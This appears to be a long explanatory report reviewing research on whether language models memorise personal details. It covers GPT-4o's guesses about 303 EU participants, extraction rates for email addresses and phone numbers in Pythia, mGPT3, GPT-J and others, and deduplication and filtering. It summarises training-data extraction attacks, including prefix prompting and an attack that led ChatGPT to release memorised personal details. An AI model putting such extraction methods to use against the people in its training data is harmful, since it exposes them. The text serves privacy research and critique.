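Staufer and Morehouse first tried the method on public figures with long, heavily visited Wikipedia articles, using 100 people for each attribute. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok-3. Precision here is the share of values selected from the model's answers that matched a true value.

GPT-4o's precision was 99% for gender, 89% for citizenship, 88% for sexual orientation, 83% for date of birth, 64% for religion, 29% for medical conditions and 1% for net worth. No commercial model exceeded 8% for net worth. GPT-4o still gave very consistent answers about net worth, with a confidence score of 0.85 out of 1, so consistency is weak evidence that an answer is true. Several models also kept answering "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1", the dialling code for the United States and Canada, for phone numbers.

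The figures for dates and phone numbers need care because the matching rule accepted any answer whose text was similar enough to the true value, even if the digits differed. For famous people's phone numbers, Grok-3 had a reported precision of 91%, Gemini Flash 2.0 had 86% and GPT-4o had 16%, but two different numbers with the same country code could count as a match. The results for dates of birth show signs of the same problem. They list a recall of zero for all eight models, although a model that finds someone's only date of birth should have a recall of one. GPT-4o has surely memorised many famous people's birthdays, but its 83% can't be read as the share it gave correctly to the day.

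The control group was 100 invented people. Staufer and Morehouse recombined common first names and surnames, searched Google for each full name, and threw out any that resembled a real person's name. Confidence was lower for the invented names than for the famous ones in every model. The gap was smallest in Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. In Ministral 8B, a small open model, confidence for the invented names was almost zero.

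This comparison shows that the models respond differently to famous names than to names that can't have appeared in their training data, but it is less useful for ordinary people. The invented names paired first names and surnames from different countries, so they gave weaker clues to language or nationality than most real names do. A fairer control for Helen Marsh would be another plausible English name that belongs to nobody. Invented people also have no true values, so the tool had no correct opening letters to send for them, and this alone may have made the answers vary more.

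### What GPT-4o got right about 303 people

For the main study, Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 adults living in 19 EU countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 33, and 62% were men. Each participant chose three attributes, ran the tool on their own name and judged whether the answers were right. The tool used only GPT-4o, which was among the stronger models in the earlier test, though OpenAI has since released several better ones.

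Of GPT-4o's top guesses, 45% were correct. The rates for single attributes ranged from nearly all to none:

| Attribute | Participants who tested it | Top guess correct | Participants who said it was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Religion or worldview | 32 | 42% | 18% |
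| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The published percentages for gender, religion and date of birth work out to one or two more answers than there were participants, but this discrepancy is too small to matter.

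Staufer and Morehouse write in their summary that GPT-4o could generate 11 of the 50 attributes with at least 60% accuracy, which makes the result sound broader than it is. One of the 11 is the number of people the participant has killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of eight people. The correct answer is zero for almost everybody, and models in the earlier test answered zero about 80% of the time. Another of the 11 is awards received, which only three people tested.

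Occupation is the most informative row in the table. Twenty-five of the 30 people who tested it said their occupation was online, yet GPT-4o got only two right. It did far better on eye colour, which only a third had put online. If GPT-4o had memorised participants' web pages, their jobs should have been among the easiest facts to recover, because job titles appear next to names on staff pages and professional profiles. The tool often cut answers of several words down to one, so a software engineer may have marked "software" as wrong, which makes the failure less clear. Even so, the pattern suggests that GPT-4o was using something other than pages about these people.

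### Base rates, name clues and two leaked letters

One candidate is the base rate, meaning how common a value is in the population. A program with no information about the 303 participants would be right about 62% of the time if it always answered "male". Always answering "heterosexual" would also score well, because most adults are heterosexual. A full date of birth is much harder to guess. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of guessing one correctly at less than one in 35,000.

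Names also provide clues. A model can infer from the name "Helen" that a person is a woman without having seen her in its training text, and a Portuguese surname makes Portuguese a good guess for native language. As direct evidence of this effect, the study found that 50.3% of answers were correct for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. Answers were also correct slightly more often for participants with common names (50.0%) than for those with rare names (45.6%). Memorisation would tend to produce the reverse, because a rare name is easier to tie to one person's records.

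Such guesses go wrong for people who don't fit the pattern. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), a study of how models process first names, cautions that a name does not determine anyone's gender, ethnicity or culture. A model could confidently give the wrong first language for a woman with a Turkish surname who grew up speaking only German.

Staufer and Morehouse accept that name clues matter, but they argue that simple guessing can't explain all of the results. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high even for the less common values of gender, sexual orientation, eye colour and hair colour. If the model always gave the most common value, it would do well for people with brown eyes and badly for people with blue ones.

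This rules out the crudest kind of guessing, because a program that always answered "brown" would never be right about blue eyes. But only 54 people tested eye colour, some colour groups contained a single participant, and Staufer and Morehouse call the analysis exploratory. Blue eyes are also common in parts of Europe, though rare worldwide, so a model could link them to a Swedish or Polish name just as it links a language to one. Staufer and Morehouse say they can't fully exclude this.

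The method also gives the model a cue, the first two letters of the true value, which directly affects the minority-trait check. When a participant with blue eyes typed "blue", the tool asked GPT-4o to complete "bl", and there are few eye colours to choose from. The random openings couldn't balance this, because the program built them from letter pairs with at least one vowel. Blue, brown, green and grey all start with two consonants, so the model received "bl" only if the participant's own answer began that way.

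The neutral subject was meant to remove expectations that apply to everyone, since "Person's eye color is bl" would presumably lead to "blue" as well. But that correction affects only the 5% of the ranking that depends on probability. A test on the famous people also suggests that the true openings matter a great deal. The share of facts counted as memorised stayed between 53% and 54% as Staufer and Morehouse reduced the number of random openings from 50 to none, at which point every request contained the first two characters of a correct answer.

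Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in tests for email addresses, where a name in the prompt reveals much of the answer. A simple check for LMP2 would be to repeat each participant's requests without the true letters, or with the letters of a wrong but equally plausible value. If GPT-4o still answered "blue" when the prompt for a blue-eyed person ended in "br", the information would have to come from the name. Until someone runs this check, the high scores for gender, sexual orientation and eye colour are poor evidence that GPT-4o holds facts about private individuals. The low scores are more persuasive, because GPT-4o failed on occupations even with a hint.

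One result points towards memorisation. GPT-4o was right about 61% of the details that participants said they had seen or put online, compared with 32% of other details. However, this comparison mixes attributes, and gender is both easy to guess and almost always online, so it raises the first figure whether or not the model was trained on the person's profile. A sound comparison would take one attribute at a time, for example by comparing the model's accuracy on birthplace for people whose birthplace is online and people whose birthplace isn't, but 39 participants are too few for that.

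Staufer and colleagues concede in their later paper that a model's output alone can't prove memorisation. Namesakes are also a problem, as they were in GPTKB v1.5, because a correct answer about another Helen Marsh would count as an error for the piano repairer. An auditor could add "from Ohio" to the prompt, but the model might then produce stereotypes about Ohioans along with any facts about her.

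### What a zero count can show

GPT-4o produced none of the four phone numbers and none of the nine medical conditions that participants tested, but samples this small can't rule out quite high rates of disclosure.

Suppose GPT-4o would give the correct phone number for a share *p* of all people. The chance that it misses for *n* people in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a value of *p* is ruled out only if it would make the observed run of misses less than 5% likely. The highest value not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

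For four people, the upper bound is about 53%. A model that had memorised the phone numbers of half the population would still miss all four in about one test in 16. For nine people, the bound is about 28%. For large *n*, the formula is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It would therefore take about 300 people with no correct numbers to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below one in a thousand.

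Other evidence makes it much more likely that GPT-4o has memorised a small share of all phone numbers than half of them. None of the 1.2 million people in GPTKB v1.5 had a listed home address, so the formula gives an upper bound of 2.5 in a million for home addresses. But this bound accounts only for chance in sampling, not for gaps in the crawl and the keyword search.

The user study has similar problems, which a larger sample alone wouldn't solve. Participants chose what to test, and the four who entered a phone number may differ from everyone else. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that the tool's instruction to correct the last word often cut dates and other formatted values short, so GPT-4o might hold a phone number that the tool could never display.

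None of the 47 guesses at height was correct, which puts the upper bound on accuracy at about 6%. But if participants entered their height in centimetres, the tool sent the first two of three digits, leaving only ten possible answers. Random guesses would then be right about one time in ten, and the chance of 47 misses in a row would be less than 1%. A fault in how the tool processed numbers is a more likely explanation than the model lacking this information, and the same fault could have affected the phone numbers.

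The results may also differ in everyday use. The requests went to GPT-4o through Microsoft's programming interface. Such interfaces apply fewer safety filters than ChatGPT, so a chatbot might decline to give some of these answers. But a chatbot user can mention a person's town or employer, and Staufer and Morehouse expect such context to bring out more information.

### How participants reacted

Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a violation of their privacy. They said that 87% were not, and were unsure about the rest. Even when the outputs were correct, they considered only 5% a violation. The most common reaction was "neutral", at 68%, followed by confusion and surprise.

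People who used the tool mostly tested milder attributes such as gender, eye colour and height, so the 4% largely describes reactions to information that a stranger could often get from a photograph. It doesn't show that people don't mind what models disclose about them. Fewer than 3% of users chose to test a phone number or a medical condition, though both ranked high in an earlier survey of 155 EU residents. In that survey, Staufer and Morehouse asked how concerned people would be if a model knew or made up each of the 50 attributes. Phone number came first, with an average of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 4, followed by residence and medical condition. For sexual orientation, the most sensitive attribute that many users of the tool tested, the share comparable to the 4% was 10%, or six of 61.

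Still, 72% of participants said they would want popular models to erase or correct any personal data generated about them. The question followed a short explanation of the right to erasure under the GDPR, which may have encouraged agreement. It also covered all personal data, including the phone numbers and diagnoses that few had dared to test, so the result doesn't contradict the low rate of perceived violations.

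Participants gave different reasons. Some felt that the data belonged to them and that they alone should decide how others use it. Some feared misuse, and others worried about accuracy. One wanted deletion because the generated data "might be riddled with errors". More than half of GPT-4o's top guesses were wrong, so a person could reasonably want a correction without feeling that the model had exposed anything. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of personal information that chatbots infer about their users, suggests that people may also object to what a system concludes from a fact about them, even if they accept that it has seen the fact.

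## Measuring how often contact details are reproduced from training text

The user study covered only four phone numbers, and nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4o's training text to see whether it included them. If the developers of an open model have also published its training text, researchers can extract thousands of real email addresses and phone numbers from that text and test whether the model reproduces each one verbatim.

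If a page contains the line "Piano repairs in Dayton. Contact Helen Marsh at helen.marsh@example.com", the prompt is everything before the email address, and the attempt succeeds if the exact address appears in the model's continuation. This gives a success rate over a known number of attempts, which the near-zero counts from GPTKB could not provide. But the test assumes the user already has the exact sentence that precedes the address, which a stranger looking for Marsh's address seldom does.

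### How often Pythia reproduces a contact detail

In their 2026 paper, Subramani and colleagues ran this test on six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They checked 250 search results by hand for each of four kinds of detail, and 483 in total were genuine. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each genuine detail. The largest of the six, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly.

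The rates differ widely by type. (An IP address is a number that identifies a device or connection on the internet.)

| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers written with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
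| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The percentages imply that the sample had 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses, 61 plain phone numbers and 81 phone numbers with a country code. The rate for email addresses clearly rises with model size, increasing more than eightfold between the smallest model and the one with 2.8 billion parameters. It then stops rising, though with 214 addresses that could be chance. The phone figures are too small to show any trend. Pythia-6.9b reproduced two of the plain numbers and four of those with a country code, or six of 142 in total. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 9%.

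Pythia-6.9b reproduced parts of a contact detail more often than the whole. It gave the correct username for 26% of the email addresses and the correct domain, the part after the @ sign, for 31%. It gave the correct area code for 20% of the plain phone numbers. A domain can reveal an employer and an area code suggests where someone lives, so a partly correct answer may still disclose something about a person. But both are also easy to guess. A page about a business in Dayton will probably list a Dayton number, so a model could get the area code right without having memorised the number.

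To measure near misses, Subramani and colleagues use a similarity score. They count the single-character changes needed to turn the model's output into the true string, where a change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. They divide that count by the length of the true string and subtract the result from 1:

score = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the true string)

For example, Helen Marsh's number, 614-555-0142, has 12 characters including the hyphens. If the model writes 614-555-0199, two characters need replacing, so the score is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. An exact copy scores 1. If the output is longer than the true string, the researchers score the best-matching stretch of the same length.

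The number 614-555-0199 scores 0.83, but anyone who dialled it would reach somebody else. The score is more useful for comparing conditions, such as prompts of different lengths. When Subramani and colleagues cut the prompt from 80 tokens to 40, 20 and 10, the average score for Pythia-6.9b fell, though it was still 0.34 at 10 tokens. They take this as evidence that even short prompts are dangerous, but it doesn't mean that the model got a third of the details right, because two unrelated email addresses that end in ".com" share several characters and would score above zero.

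### Why the rate does not give a total for the Pile

The Pile has an estimated 12.6 million email addresses. The sample doesn't support multiplying that by 19.6% to estimate that Pythia-6.9b could reproduce about 2.5 million of them. Subramani and colleagues drew the sample from five groups of sources (academic, internet, prose, dialogue and miscellaneous) to cover each one. This is sensible for testing search patterns, but it can give a small group far more weight than its share of the Pile.

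Sampling equal numbers of addresses from groups of different sizes can give the wrong overall rate. Suppose that 90% of addresses are on web pages, where the model reproduces 5% of them, and 10% are in mailing-list archives, where it reproduces 35%. A sample with equal numbers from each group gives a rate of 20%, but the true rate across the whole collection is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35%, or 8%. Correcting this error requires the rate and the number of addresses for each group, but the published rates combine the groups.

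The 12.6 million is also a count of appearances, not of different addresses. An address printed on 500 pages counts 500 times, and a model is most likely to memorise addresses repeated like this. Another problem is that the overall figure of 13.6% depends on the mix of types. Phone numbers make up 29% of the hand-checked sample but less than 2% of the estimated details of these kinds in the Pile.

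### When the prompt gives the answer away

A model that has never seen helen.marsh@example.com could still infer it from the name in the prompt. Luo and colleagues set out to measure how much apparent memorisation comes from such cues. They calculate how much of the answer each prompt already contains.

They first remove capitals, spaces and punctuation from the prompt and the address. They then look for the longest unbroken run of characters that the two have in common and divide its length by the length of the address. For email addresses they do this separately for the username and the domain, leaving out endings such as ".com", and average the two results in proportion to length. This simplifies to:

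overlap = (longest shared run in username + longest shared run in domain) ÷ (length of username + length of domain)

Suppose the prompt is "Piano repairs in Dayton. Contact Helen Marsh at". The username becomes "helenmarsh", and all 10 letters appear in the prompt. The domain becomes "example", which has 7 letters, and its longest shared run is "le", which occurs in "Helen". The overlap is (10 + 2) ÷ (10 + 7), or 0.71. If Marsh's address were tuner614@example.com instead, the username's longest shared run would be one character, and the overlap would be (1 + 2) ÷ (8 + 7), or 0.20. Reproducing the second address would be much better evidence of memorisation.

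Luo and colleagues tested three models trained on mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4. They took up to 2,000 examples from mC4 in each of 32 languages, about 49,000 in all, and prompted the models with the 100 tokens before each contact detail.

| Model | Detail | Reproduced exactly | Average overlap, successes | Average overlap, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT3, 13 billion parameters | Email | 1.08% (527) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
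| | Phone | 0.23% (118) | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion | Email | 0.75% (364) | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| | Phone | 0.19% (91) | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2, 560 million | Email | 0.23% (111) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| | Phone | 0.03% (17) | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The models succeeded mostly when the prompt already contained nearly the whole answer. When the researchers kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses fell almost to zero. French text accounted for 59 of the largest model's 118 correct phone numbers, which the researchers attribute to the many near-duplicate numbers in that text.

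Luo and colleagues write that phone numbers were reproduced only at high overlap, but their counts for individual languages include exceptions. The largest model reproduced one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20, one Swedish number with 0.33 and one Belarusian email address with none. These are the best candidates for real memorisation in the study. There may be a few more, since for most languages the researchers give only the average overlap across all successes, but such cases are clearly rare among roughly 100,000 attempts.

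The most persuasive evidence comes from details that the models could not have memorised. The researchers collected 16,826 further examples and removed any address that also occurred in the training text. The models' success on these unseen examples rose with overlap in almost exactly the same way as on the training examples. If training on an address had helped much, the models should have done better on the training examples at the same level of overlap.

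The researchers also tried prompts that contained little more than a person's name, in some versions with a second contact detail. With these prompts, the largest model produced the correct email address in about 0.06% of attempts. Across the three models, around 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail, usually with a username that closely matched the person's name. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and in each case the prompt included the person's email address, which contained the digits of the phone number.

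Finally, Luo and colleagues asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anybody. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. They call this negligible because fewer than 0.3% of the candidates were real and many outputs were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". The exposure may still matter to the people whose phone numbers appeared, though some of the matches are probably coincidences. A country with eight-digit numbers has at most 100 million of them, so digits chosen at random will often match a number printed somewhere on the web. Counting the matches a random generator produces would show how many of the 2,074 need another explanation.

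### Nineteen per cent or one per cent

The two studies used nearly the same test, yet Pythia-6.9b reproduced 19.6% of email addresses and the largest mGPT3 model only 1.08%. Language doesn't explain the gap, because mGPT3 also reproduced only about 1% of addresses in English alone (21 of about 2,000). Prompt length doesn't explain it either, since Luo and colleagues supplied more text than Subramani and colleagues did.

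Differences in the training text are a more likely cause. The Pile includes collections of emails and technical discussions in which the same signature or address can recur often enough for a model to memorise it. The sampling from five groups may have made such sources even more prominent. The mGPT3 models also spread their parameters over 61 languages. The multilingual test may have lowered its rates too by limiting each model to 15 tokens, which is too few to finish a very long address. Neither study reports how many copies of each address its training text contained, so nobody can say how much each factor matters.

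The studies also measure different things. The 19.6% includes every correct address, whether Pythia memorised it or inferred it from a name in the prompt. Luo and colleagues try to isolate memorisation, and they find hardly any in mGPT3. Their result makes it likely that Pythia inferred some of the correct addresses, but not that it inferred all of them. Pythia also reproduced 14.2% of the IP addresses, which suggests some memorisation because an IP address can't be inferred from a person's name. However, a server log may repeat the same IP address on every line, in which case the prompt would contain the answer. Calculating the overlap for the 483 details would largely settle the question without new experiments.

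Cue control can also hide memorisation. A model that has seen helen.marsh@example.com on a hundred pages may have memorised it, even if the prompt contains her name and the model could have guessed the address. When the prompt and the address overlap heavily, reproducing the address doesn't show whether the model memorised it. The comparison with unseen addresses deals with this problem for the mGPT3 models, but no such comparison exists for Pythia.

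Whether an address was memorised or guessed matters less to the person concerned, because a message sent to a correctly guessed address still reaches Marsh's inbox. The chatbot's guess may add little to what a determined stranger could do, since anyone who knows her name and her employer's domain can try the usual patterns. But the person asking may not have thought of guessing, and a chatbot that states an address with confidence makes it look confirmed. If the guess is wrong, a private message can go to a different Helen Marsh. The low rates from cue-controlled tests are therefore more reassuring about what is stored in the parameters than about what a user can obtain.

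### Earlier counts from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Concern about this kind of disclosure grew out of two studies of OpenAI models that are now old. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that showed signs of memorisation and confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data. Of these 604, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 had contact information, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals.

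*Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language account of the same research, reports that about 13% of the memorised examples contained names or contact details. Its answer to the title question is "Most likely not", but it describes a man it calls Peter W, whose work address, email address, phone number and fax number GPT-2 produced correctly. Those details were on only six web pages, all of them professional. GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people in an online conversation that occurred in a single training document. Some of the memorised text had since disappeared from the web, so the model had become the easiest place to find it.

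These counts are evidence that models disclose contact details, including those of private individuals as well as businesses, but they don't measure how often this happens. Contact information made up 5.3% of the memorised examples, but those examples came from outputs the researchers had selected because they looked memorised. Peter W had posted his details for professional contacts, and Wallace and colleagues worry that a customer service chatbot could give them out in a setting he never intended.

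Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reported much higher figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They labelled 15,000 outputs from an attack designed to make the model release training text, and 16.9% contained memorised personal details. Of the outputs with something that looked like a personal detail, 85.8% had a real one. The category was broad, covering names, birthdays, web addresses and social media accounts as well as phone numbers and email addresses. Ordinary users, who were not attacking the model, would have seen such outputs far less often.

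Nasr and colleagues checked whether a detail was real by looking it up in a large collection of web text, which they used as a substitute for OpenAI's unpublished training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter check for open models trained on the Pile. It counts an email address or phone number as verified only if it appears in both the original archive of emails from the energy company Enron and the Pile's copy of that archive. Without such a check, invented details in the right format would inflate the count.

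A finding from the ChatGPT study affects how to interpret the near-zero counts for GPT-4.1. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced and gave it the text before the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a closely related OpenAI model with less training for conversation completed 75%. The passages were evidently still in the chatbot's parameters, but the usual test missed nearly all of them. A chatbot's low rate on this test, or its failure to produce phone numbers in response to a general request, is therefore weak evidence that the developer kept them out of the training text.

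### Newer models and reworded prompts

In a newer test, *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the 200 tokens before each of 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles from the part of the Pile that comes from Common Crawl. The rates below are the paper's counts of exact matches divided by those totals. They support neither a rate of 1% nor one of 20%.

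| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Twitter handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5.7% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 9.4% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 15.5% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.2% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 9.5% | 6.6% |

Five of the seven models that Nazare and colleagues tested reproduced a larger share of phone numbers than of email addresses. They write that the models disclosed Twitter handles far more often than email addresses, and phone numbers least often, which is true of the raw counts, but they tested three times as many handles as phone numbers. The higher rate for phone numbers conflicts with the Pythia results, in which phone numbers came far behind. GPT-J reproduced 16.5% of phone numbers and Pythia-6.9b only 4.2%, although the two models are about the same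 size and were both trained on the Pile. One possible reason is that GPT-J was given a much longer prompt, which gives the model more context from the original page and is also more likely to contain a nearly identical fax number or a second copy of the answer.

The study doesn't measure overlap, so it can't separate these explanations. The problem is greatest for Llama and Qwen, because their developers have not confirmed training them on these pages.

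When the researchers paraphrased the English prompts, the models gave only about a quarter to a third as many correct email addresses and Twitter handles. Faithful translation caused a smaller drop in the multilingual models. Qwen2.5 7B gave 328 correct email addresses from the English prompts and 210 from French translations, while GPT-J fell from 726 to 121. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models can reproduce a memorised detail when prompted in another language. But a faithful translation also keeps names and digits unchanged, so a model that guessed an address from a name in English could often make the same guess in French. Testing unseen addresses in both languages would show which explanation is right.

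Everyday prompts differ from the original page even more than a paraphrase does. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared everyday prompts with the openings of training documents, using three open models with up to 32 billion parameters and measuring copying of any kind of text. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs were complete copies at least 50 tokens long. When it was ordinary sentences that were not in the training text, at most 0.03% were. However, prompts of a single common word, or no prompt at all, produced about as much copying as document openings, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and training text. Most of the text copied in those cases was licences, code and templates. These rates don't apply to contact details, because a phone number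 is much shorter than 50 tokens, but they suggest that tests with the original page overstate how much a typical question would reproduce.

The design of the model may also matter. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two small diffusion models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The models reproduced no phone numbers and very few email addresses. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models whose developers left selected tokens out of the training signal to prevent the models from copying long passages. These models showed no memorisation of book passages that appeared up to 128 times in their training data, but the test did not cover contact details.

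Apart from ChatGPT, whose size OpenAI has not published, the models in these contact-detail tests have at most 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally memorise more, but developers may now filter their training text more carefully. The published rates can't show which effect is stronger in the leading chatbots of 2026.

### Card and bank account numbers

None of these studies gives a reproduction rate for card numbers. Nazare and colleagues warn against applying their rates to financial identifiers, which they did not test. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) recommends measuring especially sensitive strings separately.

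The closest attempt concerns fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of documents. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the smallest Llama 3.2 model on about 27,600 invented financial documents, which included card numbers, security codes, international account numbers and bank routing numbers. When given the 50 tokens before each personal detail, the model reproduced 11.3% of the details, compared with 10.0% before fine-tuning. Most of its successes therefore didn't depend on training with these documents. The invented data repeated stock values such as "John Doe", which any model could guess.

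The published breakdown has separate columns for names, companies, email addresses and street addresses, but it counts card and account numbers under "other". Correct answers in that category fell from 342 to 295 after fine-tuning. That gives no sign that the model memorised card numbers, but a fall in one kind of detail could hide a rise in another.

The same paper shows why test results need to be compared with those of a model that has never seen the data. Szep's team also fine-tuned the model on private German hospital records and counted an answer as correct if it matched any patient's or doctor's name in them. With one wording of the prompt, the fine-tuned model produced 17,725 different names from the records. Szep and colleagues argue from such results that the standard test gives only a lower bound on memorisation. But the original model, which had no access to the records, produced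 17,282 of the names in them. Nearly all of these matches must be common names that a model would generate anyway.

Card numbers are much less likely to match by coincidence, because they are long and few appear in any training text, but models can still memorise long strings. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorised a random 87-character string that occurred ten times in one document, and Nasr and colleagues recovered an exact bitcoin address from ChatGPT. Researchers could measure the risk without exposing anyone by planting invented card numbers in the training text at known frequencies. Wallace and colleagues mention earlier work that planted sentences of this kind, and give one with a credit card number as an example, but there are no published rates for such sentences in the open models tested since then.

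## Why public figures dominate, and how private individuals still appear

GPT-4.1's output contains far more facts about bishops, athletes and politicians than about ordinary people, and Llama 3.1 8B ranked true facts first more often for well-known people than for lesser-known ones. This is probably because many web pages repeat the same facts about famous people, developers filter some contact details out of training text and train chatbots to decline certain requests, and most audits start from people who are already well known.

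The difference matters for Helen Marsh, the invented piano repairer from Ohio. No prompt can extract her phone number if it never entered the model's parameters, but she is still exposed if the number is there and the chatbot declines to give it or nobody has tested for it.

### Repetition favours the famous

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how strongly repetition in training text affects copying. They counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in a model's training text and in text the model generated freely, scaling the second count to an output as large as the training text. A model with perfect recall would produce each sequence about as often as it occurred in the training text. The tested models, which had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, produced sequences far less often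 than that, and almost never produced those that occurred only once in the training text.

Kandpal and colleagues measured a thousandfold rise in copying when a sequence had ten copies instead of one. If copying follows a power law, it therefore grows with the cube of the number of copies. One person whose details appear on ten pages would then account for as much copied output as a thousand people with one page each. Public figures would therefore dominate even if developers did no filtering and chatbots never refused a request.

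The exact ratio may not hold for phone numbers, which are much shorter than 100 characters, or for today's much larger models. The general pattern is more dependable, since it persisted when Kandpal and colleagues changed the sequence length, model size and decoding rule. Training for twice as long on the same text roughly tripled the copying at every level of repetition, so heavily repeated text was still copied more than rarely repeated text.

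*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested whether models could finish a passage when given its opening. It sorted passages into groups of 1,000 by number of copies, from 2 to 900. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages completed by a roughly similar amount. Models only occasionally completed passages with few copies, so rarity protects most private individuals but doesn't guarantee protection for any particular one. GPT-2, for example, reproduced the contact details of Peter W, who appeared on only six pages.

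Developers can weaken the effect by deleting duplicates before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), removing duplicates from C4 cut memorised text about tenfold. The paper counted a token as memorised only if it was in a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in the training text. Kandpal and colleagues looked for 400-character passages instead and found a reduction by a factor of about 20, but they tested models from the 2021 paper, so their result is not an independent replication.

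Deleting duplicates protects phone numbers less than these factors suggest, because the method that Kandpal and colleagues tested removes only repeated runs of at least 50 tokens. It would remove most copies of a long entry about Marsh that appeared in a dozen directories, but not her number if a dozen pages gave it in different words. Facts about a bishop would also survive, because newspapers and encyclopedias phrase them differently. Contact details often occur in copied footers and signatures, so deleting duplicates probably removes more of them than of biographical facts. This may partly explain why GPTKB lists so many religions and so few phone numbers.

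Such comparisons can't fully separate the effect of repetition from the effects of other features of text that people copy often. *Hubble* avoids this problem by randomising how often each planted text occurs. Biographies, among other texts, were inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Most of the biographies filled a template with nine details, including a name, nationality, birthday and unique identification code. *Hubble* found that memorisation depends on how often a detail occurs relative to the size of the whole training set, so a password that occurs once is memorised better in a small training set than in a large one.

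This finding suggests that larger training sets help protect private individuals. Llama 3's training set has about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger *Hubble* set. If Marsh's number stays on the same two pages while the rest of the text grows thirtyfold, its relative frequency falls thirtyfold. A celebrity gains little protection, because the added text includes more pages about them. However, the *Hubble* models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorise more from the same text. Model size therefore counteracts dilution, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger for a phone number in a leading chatbot.

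Repetition is the best-supported of the four explanations. A lack of repetition protects private individuals, because a number that appears only once among trillions of training tokens is usually not stored well enough for the model to repeat it. That protection ends if data brokers or directories copy the number widely.

### Filters remove kinds of detail, not kinds of people

Deleting a phone number before training protects the number's owner more reliably than rarity does, because the model never receives the number. Filters for collections of this size rely on search patterns. Software that uses a trained model to recognise personal details, such as Microsoft's Presidio, is slightly more accurate, but Subramani and colleagues consider it far too slow for a full training set.

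The hand checks behind their estimates for the Pile also show how accurate such patterns are:

| Kind of detail | Strings flagged | Estimated genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| The same, written with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

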